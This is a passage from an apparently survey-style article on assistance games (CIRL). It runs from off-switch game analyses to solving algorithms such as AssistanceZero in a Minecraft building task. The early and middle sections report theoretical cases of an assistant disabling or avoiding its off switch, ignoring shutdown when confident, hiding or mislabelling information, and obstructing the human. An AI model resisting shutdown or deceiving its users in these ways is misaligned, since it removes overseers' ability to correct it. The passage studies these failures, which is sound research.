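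The assistant may disable its off switch even before it is confident. In the off-switch game, it can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if there were other sources, the assistant might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. Suppose it could find out for certain from the human's diary whether the action was good. Disabling the switch and reading the diary would be worth 6, compared with 4.6 for asking a human who errs 10% of the time.

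The natural reply is that an assistant that has learned this much may know what people want. If it is certain that an action is worth +10, and it is right, it helps the human by carrying on when they press the off switch by mistake. On this view, deference was useful only because the assistant was ignorant, so it is fine for deference to disappear once the assistant is no longer ignorant.

I find this reply convincing only for an assistant that also knows the relevant facts about the world.

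Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that a machine could know someone's preferences perfectly and still not know something the person knows, such as that a bridge on the route has collapsed. The reply also assumes that the assistant's certainty is justified, but an assistant with a faulty starting point can become certain of something false.

### A mistake in the program

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studied what happens when a programmer has made such a mistake. In his games, the human recommends an action at each step and the assistant decides whether to follow the recommendation. The reward parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe route earns 1, and a risky route earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

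In one game out of ten, the assistant's reward function contains a sign error, so it values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty assistant prefers the risky route whatever θ is. The human's recommendations are evidence about θ, so they can't change its choice. In the 5% of games where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than all the other games can make up.

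A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty assistant expects to earn more by carrying on, so it ignores the instruction. If engineers hard-code the assistant to obey the button, the human can order the safe route and then press the button if the assistant disobeys. This earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But the faulty assistant will avoid the state where the button works if it can.

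Carey also considered giving the assistant as much reward for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the button reduces the assistant's reward. If avoiding it adds even a small reward, for example because the assistant can reuse the button's parts, the assistant avoids it.

The faulty assistant fails because the true reward function is not among the candidates it considers, and Bayes' rule can only move probability between those candidates. A bad prior has much the same effect. Suppose an assistant gives an action a one-in-a-million prior probability of being harmful and assumes that people press the wrong button 1% of the time. When someone tries to stop it, the probability of harm rises only to about one in ten thousand, so the assistant concludes that the person made a mistake.

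Carey's games show that uncertainty protects people only from errors the designers allowed for, and an off switch is most needed for errors that nobody foresaw. The games don't show that assistance is worse than the older design, because an ordinary machine with the same sign error would also ignore the button.

Smitha Milli and her co-authors had proposed a safeguard in 2017 in which the assistant obeys every instruction for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human permanently. Carey's counterexample is an assistant that cannot tell a good action from a bad one. It predicts the human's instructions perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

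Carey preferred a small shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, in a system with no incentive to remove or bypass it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework. Six years later, Carey and Everitt reported in *Human Control* (2023) that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

### Premises about the reasoner

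Philosopher Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that deference can fail even without a programming error. He identifies three assumptions behind the original theorem:

- The assistant maximises expected utility.
- It is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- It has perfect access to the human's actual preferences when the human responds.

The assistant needs the first two to value information. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them can prefer to avoid free information because it might be misleading. Designers might want such an agent so that it shares people's caution about risk. Exact Bayesian updating is also intractable in general, so real machines will at best approximate it. Neth argues that an assistant which gives any probability to its own updating going wrong will, in some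 situations, rationally refuse to learn.

His argument about the third assumption is easier to put into numbers. An assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always accurate, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, because the line is bad or because she is lying or deceiving herself, asking is worth

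0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The assistant therefore stops deferring if ε is above about 1.2%.

The assistant in this example still has no objection to hearing Alice's answer. With an error rate of 2%, a "no" from Alice lowers the hotel's expected value to about 2.8, still positive, so the assistant would book it anyway. Neth points out that deferring means giving up the option to ignore the answer. The theorem about free information applies only when the listener keeps that option, so an assistant can value learning from people without being willing to obey them.

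The 1.2% limit depends on the assistant being 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and on a bad hotel doing her little harm. In Russell's original version of the example, the values range from −40 to 60, and the assistant would keep deferring until the error rate reached about 31%. If the hotels Alice dislikes had an average value to her of −500 instead of −5, the limit would be about 45%. An assistant that recognises how bad the outcome could be will therefore keep asking even when many of the answers are misleading.

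But the assistant has to recognise the danger. Neth takes up Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the assistant's prior makes it confident that people would accept an orange sky, it may go ahead without asking. Neth acknowledges that not deferring can be reasonable if the prior is reasonable. However, the off-switch game was supposed to relieve designers of having to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard.

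### Moving the hard part

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has made a broader version of this complaint and regards the uncertainty as a red herring. An assistant needs a rule for updating its belief about what people want, and he argues that finding a rule that leads to a good goal is the original problem of specifying a good goal in another form. Designers now have to write a human model instead of a reward function.

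The assistant cannot tell which human model is right by watching more behaviour. Any action, including pressing the switch, could come from someone who pursues their goal well or from someone who pursues the opposite goal badly, and the assistant should obey only the first person.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in 2018. They divided an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward into actions and includes any biases. A scientist choosing between explanations that fit the data equally well would normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't help here, because several absurd explanations are always almost as simple as the simplest one possible:

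- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly irrational and values the opposite.
- The person has no preferences, and their planner just produces their behaviour.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include wrong ones, such as that the person always acts perfectly on their values. It argues that the explanation we would consider correct is probably more complicated, since it also has to say which actions were mistakes. To separate values from biases, a designer therefore needs assumptions about people that their behaviour can't supply.

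One reply is that a human model is easier to get right than a reward function. A reward function has to rank everything a machine might bring about, including things its designers never imagined, while the same human model can be used for many tasks, with the machine learning the details of each goal. The human model may also not need to be very accurate. In the off-switch example with 60% confidence, it is enough to assume that people are usually right about whether to press the switch, because the assistant defers at any assumed error rate below 43%, and estimates of 5% and 20% produce the same behaviour.

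This tolerance shrinks as the assistant learns. At 95% confidence, it defers only if the assumed error rate is below about 9.5%, so raising that rate from 9% to 10% is enough to stop the switch from working. Ngo's objection is therefore more serious for a confident assistant. Its designers need an accurate model of the human, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed they can't get from behaviour alone.

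### When the assistant knows things the human doesn't

Deference can fail even with a correct model and a faultless human if each player has private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original game's three moves but gives each player only a partial view of the situation. Both players still receive the same reward, and asking the human still doesn't reduce it.

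In their main example, an assistant has obtained some code to delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
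| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. A person with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a person with version 2.0 agrees, because it would be worth 2. The pair earns 1 on average.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and agrees to run it only on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues found that this is the only optimal policy pair. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though the two share the same reward.

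They also proved that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant always defers. This covers the original off-switch game, where the assistant has no information that the human lacks. If the assistant instead knows everything the human knows, there is an optimal policy pair in which it never defers. An optimal pair in which the assistant always defers also exists when it can send the human everything it has observed. In the file example, sending everything would raise the average to 2.

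Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always asks before running code when the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. When the human sees the full number, the best achievable average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. This is because the human can make good use of the extra detail if they know which type of code they have, and the assistant can tell them only by asking about one type and not the other.

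The assistant can also defer less when it is given less information or allowed to send more messages. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one additional message turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

Although these policies by definition earn the most reward for the human, Garber and colleagues are concerned about a machine that avoids oversight to maximise the reward in a model, because that reward may not capture everything people care about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice, but their theorems show that an assistant's willingness to defer is a poor measure of how well it serves someone, and that simple attempts to increase that willingness can backfire.

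### Hiding information to help

The assistant may also control what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever hide information from them. They extended the CIRL game by giving each player private observations that depend on the state and on both players' actions. An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but give the human a more informative signal.

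The first example from Emmons and colleagues is reassuring. An assistant installs software on a remote machine, and the installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can turn on logging to show the human whether it succeeded. The human then chooses whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment earns −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. With the log, the human runs it only when the software works and the pair earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant reveals its own failures. They contrast this with RLHF, where earlier work had found that a system can have an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings. They also proved that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees.

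An assistant with private information sometimes has to interfere with what a person sees in order to help them best. Suppose a person asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with their system. If the assistant can communicate only by removing items from the list, it should remove the incompatible versions. If two of the five available versions are compatible, a person choosing at random would succeed 40% of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games, every optimal policy pair involves this kind of interference.

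Someone who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because they can infer from it which versions are compatible. When Emmons and colleagues judged the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions, they proved that there is always an optimal policy pair without interference. If the assistant can send messages freely, there is also an optimal pair in which no single action interferes. In practice, though, reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

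The assistant has further reasons to interfere when the human doesn't play optimally. Suppose a person chooses between two computers and always picks the one they like better, without trying to teach the assistant anything. The assistant doesn't know whether they prefer machines built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and both available machines are of the ordinary kind. Its best response can be to mislabel one of them, see what the person picks, and use the answer to make better choices for them later. Most people would call this lying. Emmons and colleagues proved that the incentive disappears when the person and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

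A noisily rational human can also do better with less information. In another example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A short summary identifies the better setting, and a full manual also gives its value. With β = 1, a person who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time. A person who reads the manual chooses it almost every time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. On average, the person earns about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This small advantage comes from the Boltzmann formula, under which people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real people do the same.

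Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products and the assistant can hide some of them. Each player knows different things about the products' quality. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many products as it could, which in effect made the choice for them. With a more rational human, hiding products had a drawback because it wasted what the human knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with every product it hid. A formula again simulated the human's choices, so these results illustrate the theorems without testing them on people.

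### A tool for analysis

When Filan asked what assistance games could not do to reduce existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell answered that they are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said that designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce that risk by itself, because present methods cannot track the kinds of uncertainty a truly advanced system would need to track. He thought researchers could use the framework to decide what to work on, such as better estimates of uncertainty about goals, and to understand what a safe interaction with an advanced system might look like.

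Most of the objections do little to undermine the framework if it is understood as an analytical tool. Carey, Neth, Garber and Emmons all use it this way when they change an assumption of the original games and work out how the assistant then behaves. Fully updated deference is also a prediction of the model, which gives the level of confidence at which deference ends. These calculations can be useful even if nobody can write down a correct prior.

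Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because every such calculation assumes a human model that behaviour alone can't confirm. A proof that an assistant will defer therefore holds only for the human as modelled. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also made the stronger claim that giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs. This claim concerns machines people might build, so it depends on whether the premises hold for those machines, including whether a trained neural network would reason about its goal this way at all.

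## Attempts to solve assistance games, from toy kitchens to Minecraft

An assistance game has little practical use until someone can compute how the assistant should act in it. For almost a decade after 2016, researchers could do this only for very small games, where the possible goals were usually a handful of recipes or objects.

### Why exact solutions are hard

Because the assistant learns from what the human does, its plan must include an action for now and a further plan for each action the human might take next. Suppose that each player in a kitchen can add one of two ingredients or wait. A two-step plan for the assistant then involves four choices, one for the first step and one for each of the three possible human actions. Each choice has three options, so there are 3⁴ = 81 such plans. A three-step plan involves 13 choices, which allows about 1.6 million plans, and for four steps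 there are about 10¹⁹. Solvers discard plans that could never be best, but as steps are added, there are soon too many plans for them to handle.

Interpreting the human's actions is a separate difficulty, because a human who wants to be understood chooses them according to what the assistant will conclude. To interpret a reach for the teapot, the assistant needs to know what the human expects it to conclude, which depends on what the human thinks it believes, and so on without end. Searching for a lost key doesn't create this regress, because the assistant can work out in advance how likely each clue is for each hiding place. The 2016 reduction to a POMDP stops the regress, but only by assuming that both players are rational and agree on their policies before the game.

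### Teachers and learners who expect each other

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) tried to end the regress with a more realistic model of the human, borrowed from research on how people teach. A good, or "pedagogic", teacher picks examples that will lead the learner to the right idea, and a good, or "pragmatic", learner knows that the teacher picked them for this reason.

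In their version the human wants a meal, not a well-informed assistant, and teaches only as far as teaching helps to get the meal cooked. The human is noisily rational and sees the assistant's action before choosing their own. Two formulas describe how the players respond to each other:

P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a^H | s, b, a^R, θ)

The top line is the Boltzmann formula, except that the value Q now depends on the assistant's belief b as well as on the state. The bottom line is Bayes' rule. The two lines are circular because the value of an action depends on the belief b′ it will produce, and b′ depends on how valuable the action would be under each θ. A solution is a fixed point, a set of values that satisfies both lines. The algorithm finds a fixed point for each step, working backwards from the end of the game.

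Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. In one scenario, the human wants soup, but the assistant at first believes they want salad, which needs spinach. The human waits on the second turn. A literal assistant, which assumes the human acts as if the assistant already knew the goal, doesn't work out what they want. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and concludes that the human wants soup.

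They then computed how often the pair would cook the right meal when there were four recipes:

| Simulated human | Expert human, literal assistant | Pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large unless the human is close to random. But both players change between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the human teaching and how much from the assistant expecting to be taught. The simulated human also followed exactly the formula that the assistant assumed.

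A game can have several fixed points, like the two codes for tea and coffee. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever convention seems most obvious, such as pressing a blue button to ask for a blue object, but their algorithm cannot predict which one people will choose.

### A faster algorithm and a small study

Malik and colleagues found a large saving in 2018. The POMDP from the 2016 paper has to consider every decision rule for the human, and with three human actions and three recipes there are 27 of them. Their insight was that a solver working backwards from the end of the game can calculate the human's best action directly. When it evaluates a plan for the assistant, it already knows how the plan continues after each human action and what that continuation is worth under every θ. The human knows θ, so they will choose whichever action leads to the most reward:

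V(s, θ; plan) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a^H of Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V(s′, θ; rest of the plan after a^H).

This is called the modified Bellman update, after the Bellman equation, the standard equation for the value of a state. At each step the solver compares only the assistant's actions, which reduces computation by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. Malik and colleagues proved that the policy is still optimal. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, replacing the maximum with an average over the human's noisy choices gives the best policy for helping them.

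With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. Adding ingredients was harder, because each one gives both players another action. With three ingredients, the standard method had found no solution after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also added the same idea to approximate solvers, which could then handle six or seven ingredients, and one of their games had about 10¹⁰ states.

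In the solutions to these games, the human sometimes gives up a chance to make progress to show the assistant what they want. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. The human then prepares tomatoes if they want soup, but does nothing if they want a sandwich, because both recipes also use bread and preparing it would leave the assistant unsure. This pair always makes the right meal, while an expert human paired with a literal assistant failed up to half the time.

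Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the assistant is wrong about the human. They trained four assistants, each with a different human model, and paired each of them with four simulated humans in a game with four recipes. The human's behaviour made most of the difference. Averaged over the assistants, the success rates were:

- 94% with a rational human who taught
- 91% with a noisy human who taught
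- 70% with a rational human who did not teach
- 41% with a noisy human who did not teach

Each of the four assistants succeeded between 66% and 77% of the time, averaged over the humans. A literal assistant that expected a rational human made the right meal every time when paired with a rational teacher. In this kitchen, success depended much more on whether the human taught than on whether the assistant expected teaching.

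They finished with a small study of twelve real people, ten of whom had a technical background. The participants cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Each task allowed two steps and had between two and five possible recipes. Overall, the pragmatic robot did only marginally better than the literal one (p = 0.08). It was significantly more successful when there were five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot.

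Malik and colleagues told the participants beforehand which robot expected teaching and which would simply observe, so the study is weak evidence that people teach a machine without prompting. However, many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

### Humans who are not teaching

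An assistant that expects the human to teach it infers more from each action, so it can go badly wrong if the human is just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a person who shows an assistant how to cross a park. Walking on the pavement is always fine, and the assistant is trying to learn whether the grass is fine too. If it is, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is fine.

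Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, and the human takes the pavement. A literal assistant lowers that probability to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3. A pragmatic assistant lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed but the human was not teaching and just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic assistant is wrongly certain that grass is not allowed.

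Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking a literal human for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Write U for the reward that a pair earns, with the human named first:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof takes three short steps:

- The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so no other assistant does better with that human.
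- A pedagogic human is someone who does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human would.
- The literal assistant is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help.

This holds in any game where the players share a reward, as long as the pedagogic human improves on the literal one, even if the teaching is imperfect.

Milli and Dragan tested whether real people fit the theory by reusing data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. The participants moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or penalised, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants earned points only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan then measured how often each kind of assistant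 could identify the true reward function from a route.

As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal assistant did slightly better than the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic assistant had no advantage even though it used a leading cognitive model of teaching with parameters fitted to this kind of data.

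Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group taught more than others, and found some evidence for this. But an assistant that estimated how much each person was teaching did no better. They explain that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can still lead to worse conclusions. For example, people might take a certain path 90% of the time if grass is allowed and 80% if it isn't. A model that estimates 60% and 50% predicts poorly, but it correctly treats the path as evidence that grass is allowed. Estimates of 85% and 86% are much more accurate, but they make the path evidence that grass isn't allowed.

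They suggest that designers might do better to build simple assistants that people find easy to teach. But their experiment measured how accurately the assistant identified the reward rather than how much it helped, and the 2016 grid experiment showed that an assistant can be helpful without an accurate estimate of the reward.

### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by trial and error, had mastered complicated games such as Go, so it was an obvious way to tackle larger assistance games. Emmons and colleagues cite an experiment in which Woodward and colleagues (2020) trained networks on a small assistance game, and the networks developed their own ways of passing information from one player to the other. But the forum post *human ai collaboration* called assistance games "extremely intractable to solve", because deep reinforcement learning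 struggles to learn a person's preferences while coordinating with them. The post recommended working on parts of the problem instead.

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues took on the whole problem with a building task based on the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Only the human can see the plan, which comes from a collection of houses that people designed freely in an earlier project. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1 point.

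Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot. A good assistant can therefore do useful work while it is still uncertain about the plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues began with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but it built none of the house when the plan was hidden. The best of many variants built 7% and needed an extra training signal for placing the right kind of block. It also received reward only for its own actions, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

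They think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy. Much of the reward depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess by the assistant was often wrong. An untrained assistant places blocks more or less at random, so nearly all its placements are mistakes, and the clearest signal in the early rewards favors not building at all. PPO learned to stop building and didn't improve after that.

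### How AssistanceZero works

The algorithm that succeeded, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know what each move leads to and what it earns. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. Its network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, or heads:

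- The policy head gives the probability of choosing each assistant action.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each kind of block at each position.
- The human-action head predicts what the human will do next.

The goal head handles 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals without listing them. It needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to estimate the reward for an action because each block contributes to the reward separately. If a position should hold wood with probability 0.6 and stay empty with probability 0.4, placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Separate probabilities cannot express a belief that the walls are either all wood or all stone, so the network has to capture such connections by revising the probabilities for many positions together after each human action.

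To choose an action, the program simulates possible continuations, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats these steps, 100 times for each decision during training:

1. Pick an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the human-action head.
3. Work out the next state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
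4. Continue until it reaches a new situation, use the value head to estimate the rest, and update the estimates for all the actions that led there.

The search usually finds better actions than the policy head would choose alone, so training adjusts the policy head to match the search. The other heads learn from what happened in each practice game and from that game's true plan.

With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used only the policy head, so the search was useful mainly for generating training examples. A version without memory, whose network could not carry information from one step to the next, did not help at all.

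### Eight models of a human builder

An assistant trained with a simulated human may not work well with a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were trained to build the house as well as possible, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model is close to the noisily rational human of earlier work. Three used behaviour cloning, or learning to imitate recorded actions. The last three used piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but stays close to what a behaviour-cloned model would do.

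All the imitation relied on only 18 building sessions by five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers trained one cloned model and one piKL model on each half and on the combined data. In this table, a lower prediction error means the model assigned higher probability to what real people did when building alone.

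| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, building alone | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, with a helper | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, combined | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, building alone | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, with a helper | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
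| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The cloned models predicted people well, but their small errors accumulated and they fell behind. The piKL models predicted people almost as well and built at close to human speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reward-maximising models the worst. This result is a practical argument against relying on noisy rationality, at least in a task with thousands of possible actions.

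The search in the chosen human model, piKL with the combined data, assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so the model never picks an action in order to teach the assistant. Any teaching has to come from habits in the recorded sessions. AssistanceZero therefore computes an approximate best response to one fixed human model and leaves out the mutual reasoning that the earlier kitchen algorithms included.

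### Tests in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with analogues of two common ways to train assistants. For the first, they generated 10,000 sessions with a cloned human, removed the plans, and trained a network to predict the next action, as autocomplete does. For the second, they trained this network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. The second method resembles supervised fine-tuning, the stage before RLHF in which a language model learns from examples of good answers.

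| Assistant | Share of house it built | Actions by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 |
| Next-action prediction | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and saved the human about 65 actions. The comparison favours it in one respect, because the imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise for about eight million steps. But being able to practise without an expert to copy is also one of the method's real advantages.

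In the study with real people, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders and without knowing which helper was which. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants especially liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

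The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with a full version of RLHF. They explain that people usually compare single responses in RLHF, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They point out that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but the results don't show how a well-designed RLHF assistant would perform in this game.

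The game also avoids much of what makes human goals difficult. Every goal is an arrangement of blocks, the assistant is given the exact rule for how any arrangement earns reward, and the practice houses resemble those in the test. During training, the program calculated the reward from the true plan and used the plan to correct the goal head. Someone who wants help with an essay or a business decision has no such plan for a computer to check. The participants also didn't have to work out what they wanted, because they followed a transparent blueprint on the screen. The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer one of a vast number of goals, and help while still uncertain which it is, provided that its designers know what form the goals take.

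### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that its policy is close to the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues looked for such guarantees in their simpler repeated game, in an ICML 2026 paper. The human has a new θ in each round, and only what the players have learned carries over. Unlike in a CIRL game, the assistant sees the reward after each round, but not what other responses would have earned.

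They measure success by assistance regret. For a fraction α and T rounds, it is

α · (reward of the best fixed policy pair in hindsight) − (reward the players actually earned).

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because there are so many. With ten possible values of θ and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁰ human policies and 4⁴ assistant policies, or about 268 million pairs. By fixing one response to each human action, the assistant's policy in effect offers a set of options, and the human picks whichever suits the current θ. But adding an option helps less if the set already has many good ones. The algorithms exploit these diminishing returns to quickly find a pair guaranteed to achieve 63% of the optimum. If the best pair would average 0.9 a round, the guarantee approaches 0.57.

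The proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more assumes that RP ≠ NP, which means that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve a large class of apparently intractable problems.

The players also have to coordinate while learning separately. In the solution by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human's algorithm uses past values of θ to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player. It follows the human's policy and rarely changes it. The assistant learns from experience which response earns the most reward after each human action, and adapts quickly when the human's policy changes. The total regret is at most the regret of the computed pairs plus the regret incurred while the assistant adapts to each change.

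With these algorithms, halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, it takes only about four times as many, which is essentially the best possible rate.

The guarantee requires that the values of θ not depend on what happens in the game, so it doesn't cover people whose wishes change in response to the help they get. It also requires the human to follow a demanding algorithm. The results show what two well-designed learners could achieve together but leave open how an assistant should learn alongside an ordinary person.

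### Solving a game in one round of reasoning

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac returned to the subject of teaching and identified a class of games that are easy to solve exactly. Their method starts with a human who acts as if alone. A literal assistant learns from that human, a pedagogic human anticipates the literal assistant, and a pragmatic assistant interprets the pedagogic human. These games need no further steps to solve exactly.

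Their block-building example from earlier shows how this works. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

If a literal assistant's prior belief b in the wide shape is below one third, a human who wants that shape has no move that corrects the assistant. The assistant completes the tall shape even after the human places a block at the side. If the human places a block on top instead, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds a block at the side.

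The pedagogic human expects a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. Take b = 0.2 and give the assistant a Boltzmann formula with β = 1. After a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape is one third, so another block at the side is worth 0.67 to it and a block on top is worth 1.33. It chooses the side with probability 0.34. The human's moves then have these values:

| Human places a block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the tall shape |
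|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Because the assistant can make mistakes, someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to start on top, which leaves the assistant in less doubt. A pragmatic assistant can then read a block at the side as a request for the wide shape, whatever its prior belief, and the pair always builds the right shape. If the assistant never made mistakes, both moves would be worth 2 to someone who wants the tall shape, and neither would clearly show which shape the person wanted.

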